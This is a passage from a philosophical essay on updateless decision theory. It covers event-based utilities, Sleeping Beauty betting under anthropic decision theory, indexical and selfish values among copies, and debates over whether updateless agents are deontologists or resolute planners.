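Counterfactual mugging also makes it hard to decide what to hold fixed when comparing agents. If the updateless and causal agents share only a desire for money, the updateless agent ends up $100 poorer on tails and $10,000 richer on heads, and we still need weights to say which agent does better overall. If they share the full goal specification, including weights of one half, we can score their policies by it, and the updateless agent gets 4,950 and the causal agent 0. But a defender of causal decision theory need not accept this result, and will object to averaging over a heads world that the agent knows to be unreal.

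### Utility without complete worlds

The argument for the wide reading assumes that there are complete histories to score. Abram Demski rejects this assumption in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), which argues against a view Demski calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a full physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision. If people care about beauty and the universe is made of quarks, such a function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks, which is the same difficulty as in Slepnev's paperclip problem.

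Demski's own position draws mostly on logical induction, a framework in which an agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with bets that guarantee a loss. To show that even orthodox expected utility theory can do without complete worlds, Demski first sketches a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utilities belong to events. An event is anything the agent can think about, such as "I leave the umbrella at home". The utility of an event has to be consistent with the utilities of its parts. For any event E and any way of dividing it by a further event A,

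U(E) = [U(E and A) × P(E and A) + U(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] / P(E)

For the first walker, "I leave the umbrella at home" divides into getting wet and staying dry, and the formula gives it the same utility as before, 4. She could keep dividing, for example by splitting "staying dry" according to whether she meets a friend, and she would never have to reach a complete world.

A preference can then make sense even if no computer could calculate it from a complete description of the world. Demski's example is a button that the agent can press on any day, where pressing it at some point is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that searched an endless record of days for the first press would run forever if there was none, so this utility function isn't computable. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose this probability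 starts at one half, and the agent thinks each day is half as likely as the day before to be the day of the first press. The utility it expects from simply continuing falls from 0 to about −3.3 after one day without a press, and to −6 after two. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent would press it immediately.

Kosoy's article excludes this kind of preference. Consider a series of histories in which the agent presses the button later and later. Each history is as good as the one before, but their limit, in which the agent never presses the button, is much worse. Kosoy requires that the limit of such a series never be worse than the histories in it, and argues that the paradox then disappears. A reviewer of Demski's post also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, and showed that the theory of events doesn't always help. Suppose someone presses the button only if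 and when a randomly chosen program halts. The probability of a press is then Chaitin's constant, which is also uncomputable.

The reviewer agreed that physics is the wrong language for preferences, but thought one could fix this and keep the utility function. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy discusses in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent gets a guaranteed level of expected utility as long as the true environment is in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe people or paperclips and leave the microscopic details open. Demski replied that human values move between ways of describing the world, as when someone tries to reconcile the values of a classical economist with those of a hippie. Reconciling them might never produce a utility function defined over one fixed set of things.

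Demski's case counts against a wide reading that depends on a weighted list of complete worlds. It is a much weaker objection to Nesov's version, which needs only a definition of U and derives any worlds from it. An updateless agent could also use Jeffrey and Bolker's events directly. It would treat "I follow policy *f*" as an event and compare the utilities of such events under its prior. Each of those utilities is a probability-weighted average, so this agent would have no separate function over outcomes that the narrow reading could identify as its goal.

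## Copies, selfish values and the missing place for "me"

A utility function over whole histories has to score histories in which the agent appears more than once. Suppose Omega copies an agent and each copy gains $10. The programmer must decide whether this is worth twice as much as one agent gaining $10, or the same. Both copies are in one world, so the weights on the worlds don't determine the answer, and the utility function has to specify it.

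An agent that updates also needs to know how likely it is to be one copy rather than the other. A policy-level agent does not need this probability. The histories that UDT1.1 scores already include what every copy does and receives, and its policy specifies an output for each copy, as it did for the two numbered copies. Both copies therefore do the same calculation. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post, sums up the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

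### A bet at every awakening

The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga popularized among philosophers in 2000, shows how much depends on the utility function. In the standard version, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters wake her on Monday however a fair coin lands. If it lands tails, they also give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday.

Halvers argue that she knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she has learned nothing new. Thirders reply that she could be in any of three awakenings that feel exactly alike, and only one of them follows heads.

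Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns the problem into a bet. At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so her policy for a coupon priced at *x* pounds is either to buy it every time or never to buy it. If she buys, she loses *x* once on heads and gains 1 − *x* twice on tails. If her utility function adds her winnings over awakenings, the policy of buying is worth

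½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

which is positive when *x* is below 2/3. If her utility function averages her winnings over awakenings, the same policy is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

and she should buy only when *x* is below 1/2. At a price of 60p, buying is worth 10p to the Beauty who adds and −10p to the Beauty who averages.

These limits are the probabilities that thirders and halvers give to tails, but both calculations used only the coin's probabilities. The adding Beauty counts tails double because she collects twice. As with Eli's factors, we could move this factor of two from utility to weight. If we gave tails twice the weight of heads and counted one coupon in each world, her choices would be the same.

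We therefore can't read Beauty's beliefs off her bets. Suppose she does update when she wakes, and wants her total winnings to be as large as possible. The most she will pay depends on both her probability for heads and her decision theory:

| | Causal: counts only the coupon in front of her | Evidential: counts both coupons on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halver | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

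Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, points out that the evidential thirder bets as if heads had a probability of only 1/5. She gives tails extra probability for its additional awakening, then also counts the additional coupon. She buys the coupon at 75p, although on Sunday she would have expected this policy to lose 12.5p on average.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that in additive decision problems, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her overall expected payout, while a halver sometimes doesn't. This gives some support to thirding, but only for a Beauty who already wants the largest total. It gives her no reason to prefer the total to the average.

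### Armstrong's principles

Armstrong calls his approach anthropic decision theory, and describes it as the version of UDT for problems about one's own existence and location. It uses the ordinary probabilities of the coin, Beauty's utility function and the fact that her copies are identical. In place of a probability of being at a particular awakening, it has three principles:

1. Consistency over time: an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless its later self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences.
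2. Irrelevant outside details: if two problems have the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about.
3. Irrelevant inside details: if identical copies are bound to decide alike, only the outcomes in which they decide alike matter. Agents should make the same decision in any two problems that match in those outcomes and their utilities.

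Consistency is enough when Beauty has the same goals as her later selves. On Sunday she calculates which policy is best and commits to it. The drug erases only Monday, so she remembers the commitment on both days. In the incubator variant, nobody exists on Sunday. A machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, in separate identical rooms. Armstrong argues that starting with an original Beauty and copying her would change only an outside detail, so the people in the rooms should do what she would have wanted.

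A selfless Beauty, who cares only about some cause and gives all her winnings to it, will pay up to 2/3 because two coupons bring the cause twice as much as one. She will also pay up to 2/3 if she wants to maximize total welfare, but only up to 1/2 if she wants to maximize the average welfare of her copies.

The average becomes less tidy if it includes other people. Suppose Beauty also cares about *n* bystanders who don't bet. The world has 1 + *n* people on heads and 2 + *n* on tails, and the highest price she will pay is

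(2 + 2*n*)/(4 + 3*n*)

This is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.57 with one and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows. Halvers have a similar difficulty. Under their usual rule, the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if randomly selected from some class of observers, and the answer depends on who belongs to the class. Armstrong links this dependence to the question of whose welfare is included in the average.

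### Two ways to be selfish

Selfish copies disagree about which of them should gain, so they can't simply adopt a common plan. To work out what they should do, Armstrong calls one Sleeping Beauty and the other Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it could be either. If it lands tails, both exist.

He then distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, based on rival philosophical accounts of personal identity. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the individual with her own physical history. If Snow White exists and she doesn't, nothing that happens matters to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever exists on heads, since that person has exactly her psychology, but on tails she cares only about herself. With these preferences, buying the coupon gives Beauty the following utilities:

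| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected utility | | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |

The physically selfish Beauty pays up to 2/3 and the psychologically selfish one up to 1/2. They differ only in how they value a world in which Beauty herself was never created, a question few people who call themselves selfish will have considered.

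Armstrong needs the principle of irrelevant inside details for these two results. The physically selfish Beauty's expected utility is half that of a Beauty who wants the greatest total, and halving every utility doesn't change a decision. The psychologically selfish Beauty's utilities match those of a Beauty who wants the highest average. A causal decision theorist denies that Beauty may treat her copy's choice as tied to her own, and could object that the principle assumes she may. Armstrong answers that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and its own future copies to decide this way.

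For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking, which is a restriction on the decisions two agents could jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. For example, if two identical agents believe they will decide alike, they do. The belief that they will decide differently isn't self-confirming, because both act on it in the same way and so decide alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking. Where several linkings are possible and favour different agents, the theory needs a fair way to divide the gains, which he doesn't supply.

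### Winning a bet and knowing the truth

Armstrong applies the theory to two paradoxes. In the Presumptuous Philosopher, physicists have not determined whether the universe holds a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who extends the thirder's reasoning concludes, before anyone runs an experiment, that the universe is almost certainly the larger one, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. For simplicity, Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion.

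If the philosopher wants the greatest total welfare, the extreme odds make sense, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers win the bet. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, because he doesn't care about the others' winnings. But this holds only for psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher is sure to exist in the larger universe and has one chance in a trillion trillion of existing in the smaller. By the reasoning in the table above, he should offer the same odds as the altruist, but he can't explain them by other people's winnings.

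In the Doomsday argument, halvers' reasoning about whole populations suggests that humanity will die out soon, because a person is more likely to find herself among the humans who have lived so far if few others follow. Armstrong replaces the prediction with a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event that ensures humanity's survival occurs, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. Suppose each event has a probability of one-half, and five times as many people will live in total if humanity survives. An agent who wants the highest average welfare values the second coupon three times as much, because it might pay out in the smaller population, where £1 raises the average more. She bets as someone who feared extinction might, but she still gives survival a probability of one-half.

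Carlsmith thinks this leaves the epistemic questions unanswered. Someone who wonders whether the universe contains vast numbers of copies of him wants to know what kind of world he lives in, and he can't learn that from a betting policy. Bets also don't always reveal beliefs, as Matolcsi's bet on hyperinflation showed. In Carlsmith's example, he thinks there is a one-half chance that someone has poisoned his sandwich, but he still refuses to bet on it at even odds.

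Armstrong would reply that the question about belief has no single answer. If the experimenters repeat Beauty's experiment many times and she always guesses tails, she is right in two-thirds of her guesses but in only half of the experiments. Either figure could count as the long-run frequency, and Armstrong argues that the usual foundations of probability don't determine which is right. He adds that people have no reliable intuitions about duplication and amnesia because their ancestors never faced either.

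The two positions disagree less about how to act than about whether an agent's existence is evidence that it lives in a crowded world. Carlsmith prefers the thirder's rule as an account of belief, but he also thinks that people who dislike how they would bet can change their bets without changing their beliefs. An evidential thirder could therefore turn down the 75p coupon because buying is a bad policy, while still thinking that tails is twice as likely as heads. An updateless agent never has to decide whether its existence is evidence of a crowded world, because it starts with weights on worlds of every size and keeps them.

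Dai himself has doubts about turning rules of belief into preferences. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists this among UDT's open problems and asks whether the different approaches to anthropic reasoning really are different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. Armstrong's point about our ancestors makes this harder to answer. If evolution gave people no sound intuitions about what to believe after duplication, it probably also gave them no settled view on whether to add or average the welfare of their copies.

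### A function with no place for "me"

Armstrong could write down selfish utilities only by giving the copies names. Beauty doesn't know which name is hers, and she can't learn it from a function on histories. Suppose two copies of an agent wake in rooms 1 and 2, and there is one bar of chocolate. Each copy prefers the history in which the chocolate goes to its own room, and each would describe this preference as "chocolate for me". But both run the same program with the same U, and whether U ranks one history higher or ranks them equally, it can't match both copies' preferences.

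Such preferences are indexical: what they refer to depends on who has them, and when and where. Armstrong compares two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists indexical values as its first problem. UDT avoids the problem because the kind of input its utility function takes assumes that the agent has no such values, but Dai notes that humans seem to have them.

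He had looked for an explanation in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), which considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first has a utility function over its own perceptions, as does AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its observations by considering every computable environment. The second is an updateless agent whose utility function contains a detailed description of the agent itself. The third begins by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

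### Picking oneself out by a description

The agent with a description of itself fits Dai's formalism without change. Its U can assign higher utility to histories in which a person with certain memories and a certain body does well. In counterfactual mugging, the description matches a person in both the heads world and the tails world, so the agent pays Omega. The agent is also consistent over time, because U never changes.

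Dai objects that humans can't be built this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. One commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer, such as "the person whose brain this is", which picks out one individual without describing him. A computer uses a similar pointer when it stores the position of some data in a file. But moving that number to a computer with different files makes it refer to different data. Copying a person would likewise leave two identical pointers that refer to two people, which is the problem the description was meant to solve.

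A full description has trouble with copies too. If it fits both of them, U must still specify whether to add or average their welfare. If it includes a detail true of only one, such as being in room 1, then the copy in room 2 also wants the chocolate to go to room 1, since it has the same U. Another commenter observed that an agent can care about one individual's welfare without being that individual. This makes the design coherent, but "selfish" is no longer quite the right word for it.

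### Caring about every copy

One could accept that the description fits every copy and let U count them all. Armstrong calls an agent with this utility function copy-altruistic. It has no conflicts with its copies, but it can still be selfish towards everyone else.

The agent has to give up any special concern for the copy it happens to be. Dai illustrates this with someone who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Copy-altruists choose the two units, whether they add up the copies' pleasure or average it. To someone who feels that the other copy is a stranger, that choice gives pleasure away to someone else, even if they share all the same memories. The programmer also has to specify how similar another person must be to count as a copy. Who counts can change the price at which the agent bets, as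 in the bystander example.

### Keeping selfishness and losing stability

An agent that cares only about its own perceptions would choose the one unit for itself. Before the copying, though, it would have wanted the copy to choose the two units, because it might turn out to be either the original or the copy. With an even chance of each, that policy is worth 1 unit to it, and the selfish policy is worth 1/2. It would therefore want to change itself into a different kind of agent before being copied.

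A commenter thought selfishness was easy to explain, since each person's nervous system carries only that person's pleasures and pains. Dai agreed that this was an explanation, but said it led to the instability he was trying to avoid. He holds that such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as does the agent that gradually stops caring about others. Some readers doubted that anyone could state the problem in AIXI's terms. Someone replied with a simplified AIXI that has two possible environments, one for heads and one for tails. This agent refuses to pay because it updates on learning that the coin landed tails.

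The view that indexical preferences are a defect that a rational agent will get rid of leaves open what should replace them. An AI that judged itself by its current values would turn itself into an updateless agent with a fixed copy of those values. If it had already stopped caring about the heads world, it would still refuse to pay this Omega, although it would pay on future coin tosses.

Dai thinks a human might instead see the narrowing of his concern as a mistake and want to undo it. If he restores the values he had just before the toss, he pays Omega. If he goes back to before his first observation, he cares about everyone and is no longer selfish. How selfish he ends up therefore depends on how far back he goes, and consistency over time doesn't require any particular point.

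Another of Dai's readers asked whether people's values are really selfish, or whether people tacitly and wrongly assume that the experiences of others are less real than their own. In the second case, people would need to correct a belief rather than change their values. The reader suspected that no discovery about the brain would settle the question without a moral judgement about which description to use.

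### Giving utility a location

The most direct fix is to let the utility function take a location as well as a history. U(E, *i*) would then be the value of history E for the individual at location *i*, so the two copies could use the same function and still want the chocolate in different rooms.

An agent that hasn't yet observed where it is needs a weight for each location before it can apply this function. Beauty will pay up to 1/2 for her coupon if the weights of the awakenings within each world add up to 1, and up to 2/3 if every awakening gets the full weight of its world. These weights look like probabilities of being at a particular awakening, which policy-level theories had not needed, but they could equally express how much she cares about each awakening. The wide reading would include them in the goal specification for the same reason it includes the weights on worlds.

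Once the agent has these weights, it can use them to take a weighted sum of U(E, *i*) over the locations. The sum depends only on the history, so the agent again has an ordinary UDT utility function. With equal weights, either copy in Dai's example would give up one unit so that the other could have two. The copy making the choice could favor itself only by updating on which copy it is and dropping the other location's weight.

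## Whether following the best policy is itself something the agent values

The utility functions discussed so far score dollars, gliders or the welfare of copies, and none of them assigns value to following the best policy itself. Yet an updateless agent that hands over $100 on tails, knowing it will get nothing in return, can look as if it wants to do what the policy requires.

In 2010 McAllister asked what an agent that pays Omega could be thinking. He found the builder's reasoning easy to understand, because a builder who will receive the agent's earnings and knows that Omega may turn up expects to make $4,950 by programming the agent to pay. But the agent meets Omega after the coin has landed, when the builder's reason no longer seems to apply.

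### Three ways to read the agent that pays

McAllister describes three ways to understand the agent's choice:

1. All possible worlds are equally real to the agent. It acts in all of them at once and accepts a loss in one for a larger gain in another. McAllister thought this was roughly Dai's own view.
2. The agent thinks that only one world is actual, but it goes on caring about the others as much as it did at the start. After paying, it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 in a merely possible world.
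3. The agent thinks that only one world is actual and cares only about that one. All it wants there is for its act to be right, and an act is right if it maximises a fixed function that the builder programmed into the agent.

He proposes the third reading and calls such an agent a deontologist, meaning someone who judges acts by whether they follow a rule or duty. The fixed function is UDT's own formula, so it still gives heads a weight of 0.5. The agent uses that weight even when it doesn't believe it, so it can be certain that the coin landed tails and still calculate that paying scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0.

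McAllister made this proposal because it lets us describe the agent as learning. He allowed that the second reading was coherent, but found it hard to think of an agent as having learned anything if it still takes the heads world into account after seeing tails. Dai's urn agent responded to the balls it saw without changing any weights, so an updateless agent can act as if it has learned. McAllister wanted to be able to say that the agent also comes to believe that the coin landed tails.

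The third reading also works better for a case one of his readers raised. UDT may keep averaging over every possible value of a distant digit of π after the agent has learned the digit. The first reading would require the agent to regard mathematically impossible worlds as real, while the third only requires the deontologist to include them in a calculation.

### Giving up utility instead of dollars

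McAllister concluded that nobody can really mug this agent. Yudkowsky had earlier written a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs stand for everything the players care about, so that nobody can escape the problem by pointing to some other value. McAllister did the same for counterfactual mugging. In his "true" version, Omega asks for utility instead of dollars, and the deontologist has no way to hand any over. One can write its utility as 1 for a right act and 0 for a wrong one:

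| Act on tails | Dollars | Score under the fixed function | The deontologist's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | 4,950 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying gives the agent the most utility it could have, and the agent gets this utility in the actual world. Losing the $100 is no sacrifice, because the agent doesn't care about the dollars.

A commenter asked whether this made the answer true by definition. It largely does, since an agent cannot lose utility by maximising if its utility consists only of maximising. The argument also needs two functions, an outer one that rewards right acts (the last column) and an inner one that still counts dollars in both worlds (the column before it). If the inner function counted right acts too, an act would be right if it maximised the number of right acts, so whichever of paying and refusing we assumed to be right would be right. The agent's program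 must therefore contain some goal other than rightness, and by that goal the agent is still $100 worse off on tails. The narrow and wide readings differ on how much of the inner function counts as the agent's goal.

After criticism from Nesov, McAllister restricted his proposal to agents with separable preferences. He had offered his reading as an alternative to the idea that an agent cares about each world according to its probability, and agents with inseparable preferences never cared about worlds in that way. One could still call an act right if it maximised the expected value of an inseparable U.

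### What his readers objected to

One reader pointed out that we could describe any agent like this. A causal agent that refuses to pay Omega also maximises some function, and we could say that it cares only about maximising that function. McAllister answered that we don't need to, because we can explain a causal agent's choices by what it thinks might happen in the actual world. We can't explain the updateless agent's payment this way, since it knows that the coin fell tails and that paying brings it nothing. This is a reason to look for an unusual explanation, though caring about unreal worlds would explain the payment as well as caring about rightness would.

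Another objection was that choosing and valuing can be separate processes. An agent could always take the first option someone presents, but react to the results as a human would. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box or two depending on which option it heard first, and it would be happy if it got the million. We couldn't infer what makes it happy from its rule for choosing. An updateless agent might similarly pay Omega $100 and be sorry to lose it. McAllister's third reading assumes that whatever function determines the agent's acts is also what it wants to satisfy, but nothing in UDT's formalism requires this.

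A third complaint was that McAllister had put the whole agent in an opaque box and labelled its contents "right", which doesn't explain how the agent reaches its decision. He replied that the contents were open to inspection, since the builder chose every term for ordinary reasons to do with consequences. The agent needs no further justification for the terms.

McAllister accepted that his reading doesn't help us understand UDT as a decision theory. He reworded his claim that UDT agents *are* deontologists, suggesting instead that we view them *as* deontologists, and compared this to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes that stance makes sense of a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, without making any claim about its inner life. A reader thought the comparison should run the other way, because an updateless agent's function might have nothing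 to do with rights, virtues or moral laws. McAllister replied that he found an agent with strange principles easier to understand than one that thinks all possible worlds are equally actual. His case therefore rests on what people find easy to imagine, and doesn't establish what any particular agent values.

### Unusual values and an ordinary decision theory

If caring about the right act can explain an updateless agent's behaviour, perhaps an agent that follows an ordinary decision theory would behave the same way given unusual values. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz argues that one can often do without FDT by changing the agent's utility function.

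One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal agent confesses, since that shortens her sentence whatever her clone does. An FDT agent stays silent because she expects her clone to do the same.

Suppose Twinky follows causal decision theory but cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky does too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever Twinky does. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so she stays silent even though she doesn't follow FDT.

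Pride can have the same effect in a case of blackmail. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy could threaten to reveal it. A purely self-interested Donald would pay her, so she has a reason to threaten him. If he would rather ruin them both than submit, he would refuse, and if she knows this, she leaves him alone. Schwarz thinks evolution could have favoured feelings like these. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would choose one that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others.

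He doesn't claim that such an agent would always act like an FDT agent. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks that problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. The two agents can also differ when they face Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer, who threatens to cause $1 million of damage unless he is paid $1,000. A causal agent refuses to pay only if its pride is worth more than $999,000 to it. If it is, the agent refuses however often the blackmailer misjudges people, while an FDT agent's decision depends on that error rate.

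Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how we measure success. Anyone who is already facing a blackmailer does better by paying. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely anyone blackmails them. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them, but he admits he can't prove this test is better.

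In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children. A causal agent in his position doesn't, and is happier. Concern for others and pride don't explain the FDT agent's choice here. A causal agent would make the same choice only if he desired children, or were loyal to FDT's recommendations whether or not they benefited him.

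### The right act and the right kind of agent

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) has a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You have a happy life ahead of you, and no one will predict your choices again.

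An FDT agent takes Left. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking Right is certain to cost $100, while a policy of taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility.

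The example also raises a problem for McAllister's reading. If the agent cared only about acting rightly, it would take Left and burn without losing anything it valued. But the story describes someone with a happy life, who presumably values more than that. She would be giving up almost everything she cares about for the sake of a policy, and would need some other reason to do so.

MacAskill explains the disagreement by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria of rightness for acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that people who follow FDT get more of what they want over their lives, which is a claim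 about decision procedures. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game" as the other two theories.

He would apply causal decision theory to acts, rules and characters alike. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though the best character to have is a cooperative one. Both judgements can be true even if no one values cooperation for its own sake. The best character also depends on the surroundings. For example, he would hope that his child followed a theory other than FDT in a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake.

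Demski replied that UDT has a clear standard of success, because the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. MacAskill thought this standard would recommend the wrong choice in some cases. Suppose you start out believing that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then taste both and find that you prefer hummus. He argued that you should still choose avocado if your prior is the standard. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you find out. "Take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by the prior than "always take avocado", for the same reason that the walker was better off consulting her barometer.

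In the Bomb problem, Demski insists on asking how agents get into the situation. The predictor's error rate only makes sense if she could also have left the box empty, and he thinks we should count those cases too. MacAskill starts his evaluation after the agent has seen the bomb. Neither needs to assume that the agent likes taking Left.

### Plans and the preferences behind them

Philosophers had a similar dispute about plans before anyone proposed UDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Any payment arrives before it's time to drink, so by then drinking would only make you ill. If you foresee that you won't drink, you can't form the intention, and you don't get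 the money.

One solution is to change the payoffs. In less restrictive cases, people make bets or promises so that breaking a plan leaves them worse off. Robert Nozick suggested that acts can also have symbolic utility. Someone who sees one extra helping of food as standing for overeating in general has a reason to refuse it, even if that helping would do no harm.

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves it best, and that this sometimes requires resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when another act would now suit the agent's preferences better. Someone who did well to plan to drink the toxin should drink it. The plan adds nothing to the payoff of drinking, so on this view rationality requires the agent to keep to the plan whether or not it values doing so.

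Some philosophers doubt that an agent's preferences can stay the same while a plan binds it. Michael Bratman, who also thinks plans can bind, later suggested that when rationality calls for sticking to a plan against one's preferences, there may be rational pressure to change those preferences. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh 1992) treats this change as the whole solution to the paradoxes. MacIntosh was unsure whether McClennen's agents revise their preferences or merely resolve to act differently.

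MacIntosh's main case is a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. It can deter an attack only if it would retaliate, but once an attack has come, retaliating just adds to the harm. He argues that it should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. This change is rational given its original preference, because the new preference prevents attacks. If an attack comes anyway, the agent now most wants to retaliate, so retaliating still maximises its utility.

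MacIntosh then finds a problem with the new preference. An agent that simply prefers to retaliate will do so even if it learns that no threat could have prevented the attack, which makes retaliating pointless. He therefore narrows the preference to retaliating against attackers who could have been deterred. To act on it, the agent has to ask whether its readiness to retaliate could have affected the attacker's choice, and that possible effect is also what made the preference worth adopting.

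Neither approach reproduces UDT exactly. MacIntosh's agent changes its values, while Dai's U stays fixed. A resolute agent needs a plan to follow, and in counterfactual mugging it learns of Omega's offer too late to have made one. The book chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* also interprets McClennen as requiring that the agent be able to defend its plan both when making it and when carrying it out, because planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. An agent that has updated on tails can't defend paying Omega in that way, since refusing would save it $100.

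### Commitments that nobody made in advance

Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes a single general commitment to deal with the missing plan. Most people agree that anyone who could commit in advance to refusing blackmail would benefit from doing so. Schmied suggests committing now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand, including in situations one has never thought about. He calls this the great commitment and argues that anyone who makes it will act as an FDT agent does.

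On this account, decision theory can still recommend paying blackmailers and avoiding bombs, while "commitment theory" would study how people should bind their future selves to do otherwise. In this account's version of the bomb case, a terrified person reaches for the safe box but can't bring himself to take it, because he feels that this would betray his past self and that he could never live with it.

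Those feelings could mean two things. If betraying himself would make the man suffer so much that he would rather burn to death, he is an ordinary maximiser with a very strong preference for loyalty. If he would rather take the safe box but his earlier commitment prevents it, the commitment restrains him, as the ropes restrained Ulysses at the mast. Schmied describes a psychological change in what "acting correctly" means to the person, which could fit either case.

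He also argues that MacAskill's approach, which evaluates characters as well as acts, can't replace the great commitment. Suppose the agent first hears of Omega after a deterministic coin has landed tails. The coin could never have landed heads, so an agent that evaluates its own character at that point finds no benefit in being someone who pays. Only an agent that judges by what it believed earlier can count the $10,000 as a benefit.

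A commenter objected that Schmied was giving up on the meaning of "rational" to make the recommendations easier to accept. But Schmied doesn't fully endorse his own framing. When another reader compared the dispute to the one between act and rule utilitarians, Schmied replied that supporters of FDT and UDT think the seemingly irrational act is correct, and that he agrees with them. They don't treat the commitment as a separate value that outweighs the reasons for acting otherwise.

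### A bonus for keeping to the plan

We can test the idea that an updateless agent is an ordinary agent with an extra value by trying to build one that way. We start with a causal agent that updates on what it sees, and give it a bonus worth *c* dollars for paying Omega. If the coin lands tails and Omega asks for *C* dollars, paying is worth *c* − *C* and refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays any amount below *c*.

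The best policy depends on something else. If Omega is infallible, tosses a fair coin and would have given *R* on heads, a policy of paying is worth 0.5*R* − 0.5*C*. It is better than refusing only if *R* is greater than *C*. With a bonus of $150, the agent gets some cases wrong:

| Cost on tails | Reward on heads | Best policy | $150 bonus for paying | $150 bonus for following the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
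| $100 | $10,000 | Pay | Pays | Pays |
| $100 | $50 | Refuse | Pays | Refuses |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | Pay | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent that simply likes paying hands over $100 for the sake of a possible $50 but refuses to risk $1,000 for a possible $10,000. Changing the size of the utility bonus it gets from paying doesn't fix this, because any fixed bonus is too large for some rewards and too small for others.

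The agent in the last column gets its bonus for whichever act the best policy prescribes. This corrects the second row, but the agent now has to work out the best policy to know which act earns the bonus. It still fails in the third row, where $150 isn't enough to make up for losing $1,000. If we make the bonus larger than any possible cost, the agent always follows the policy and is very close to McAllister's deontologist.

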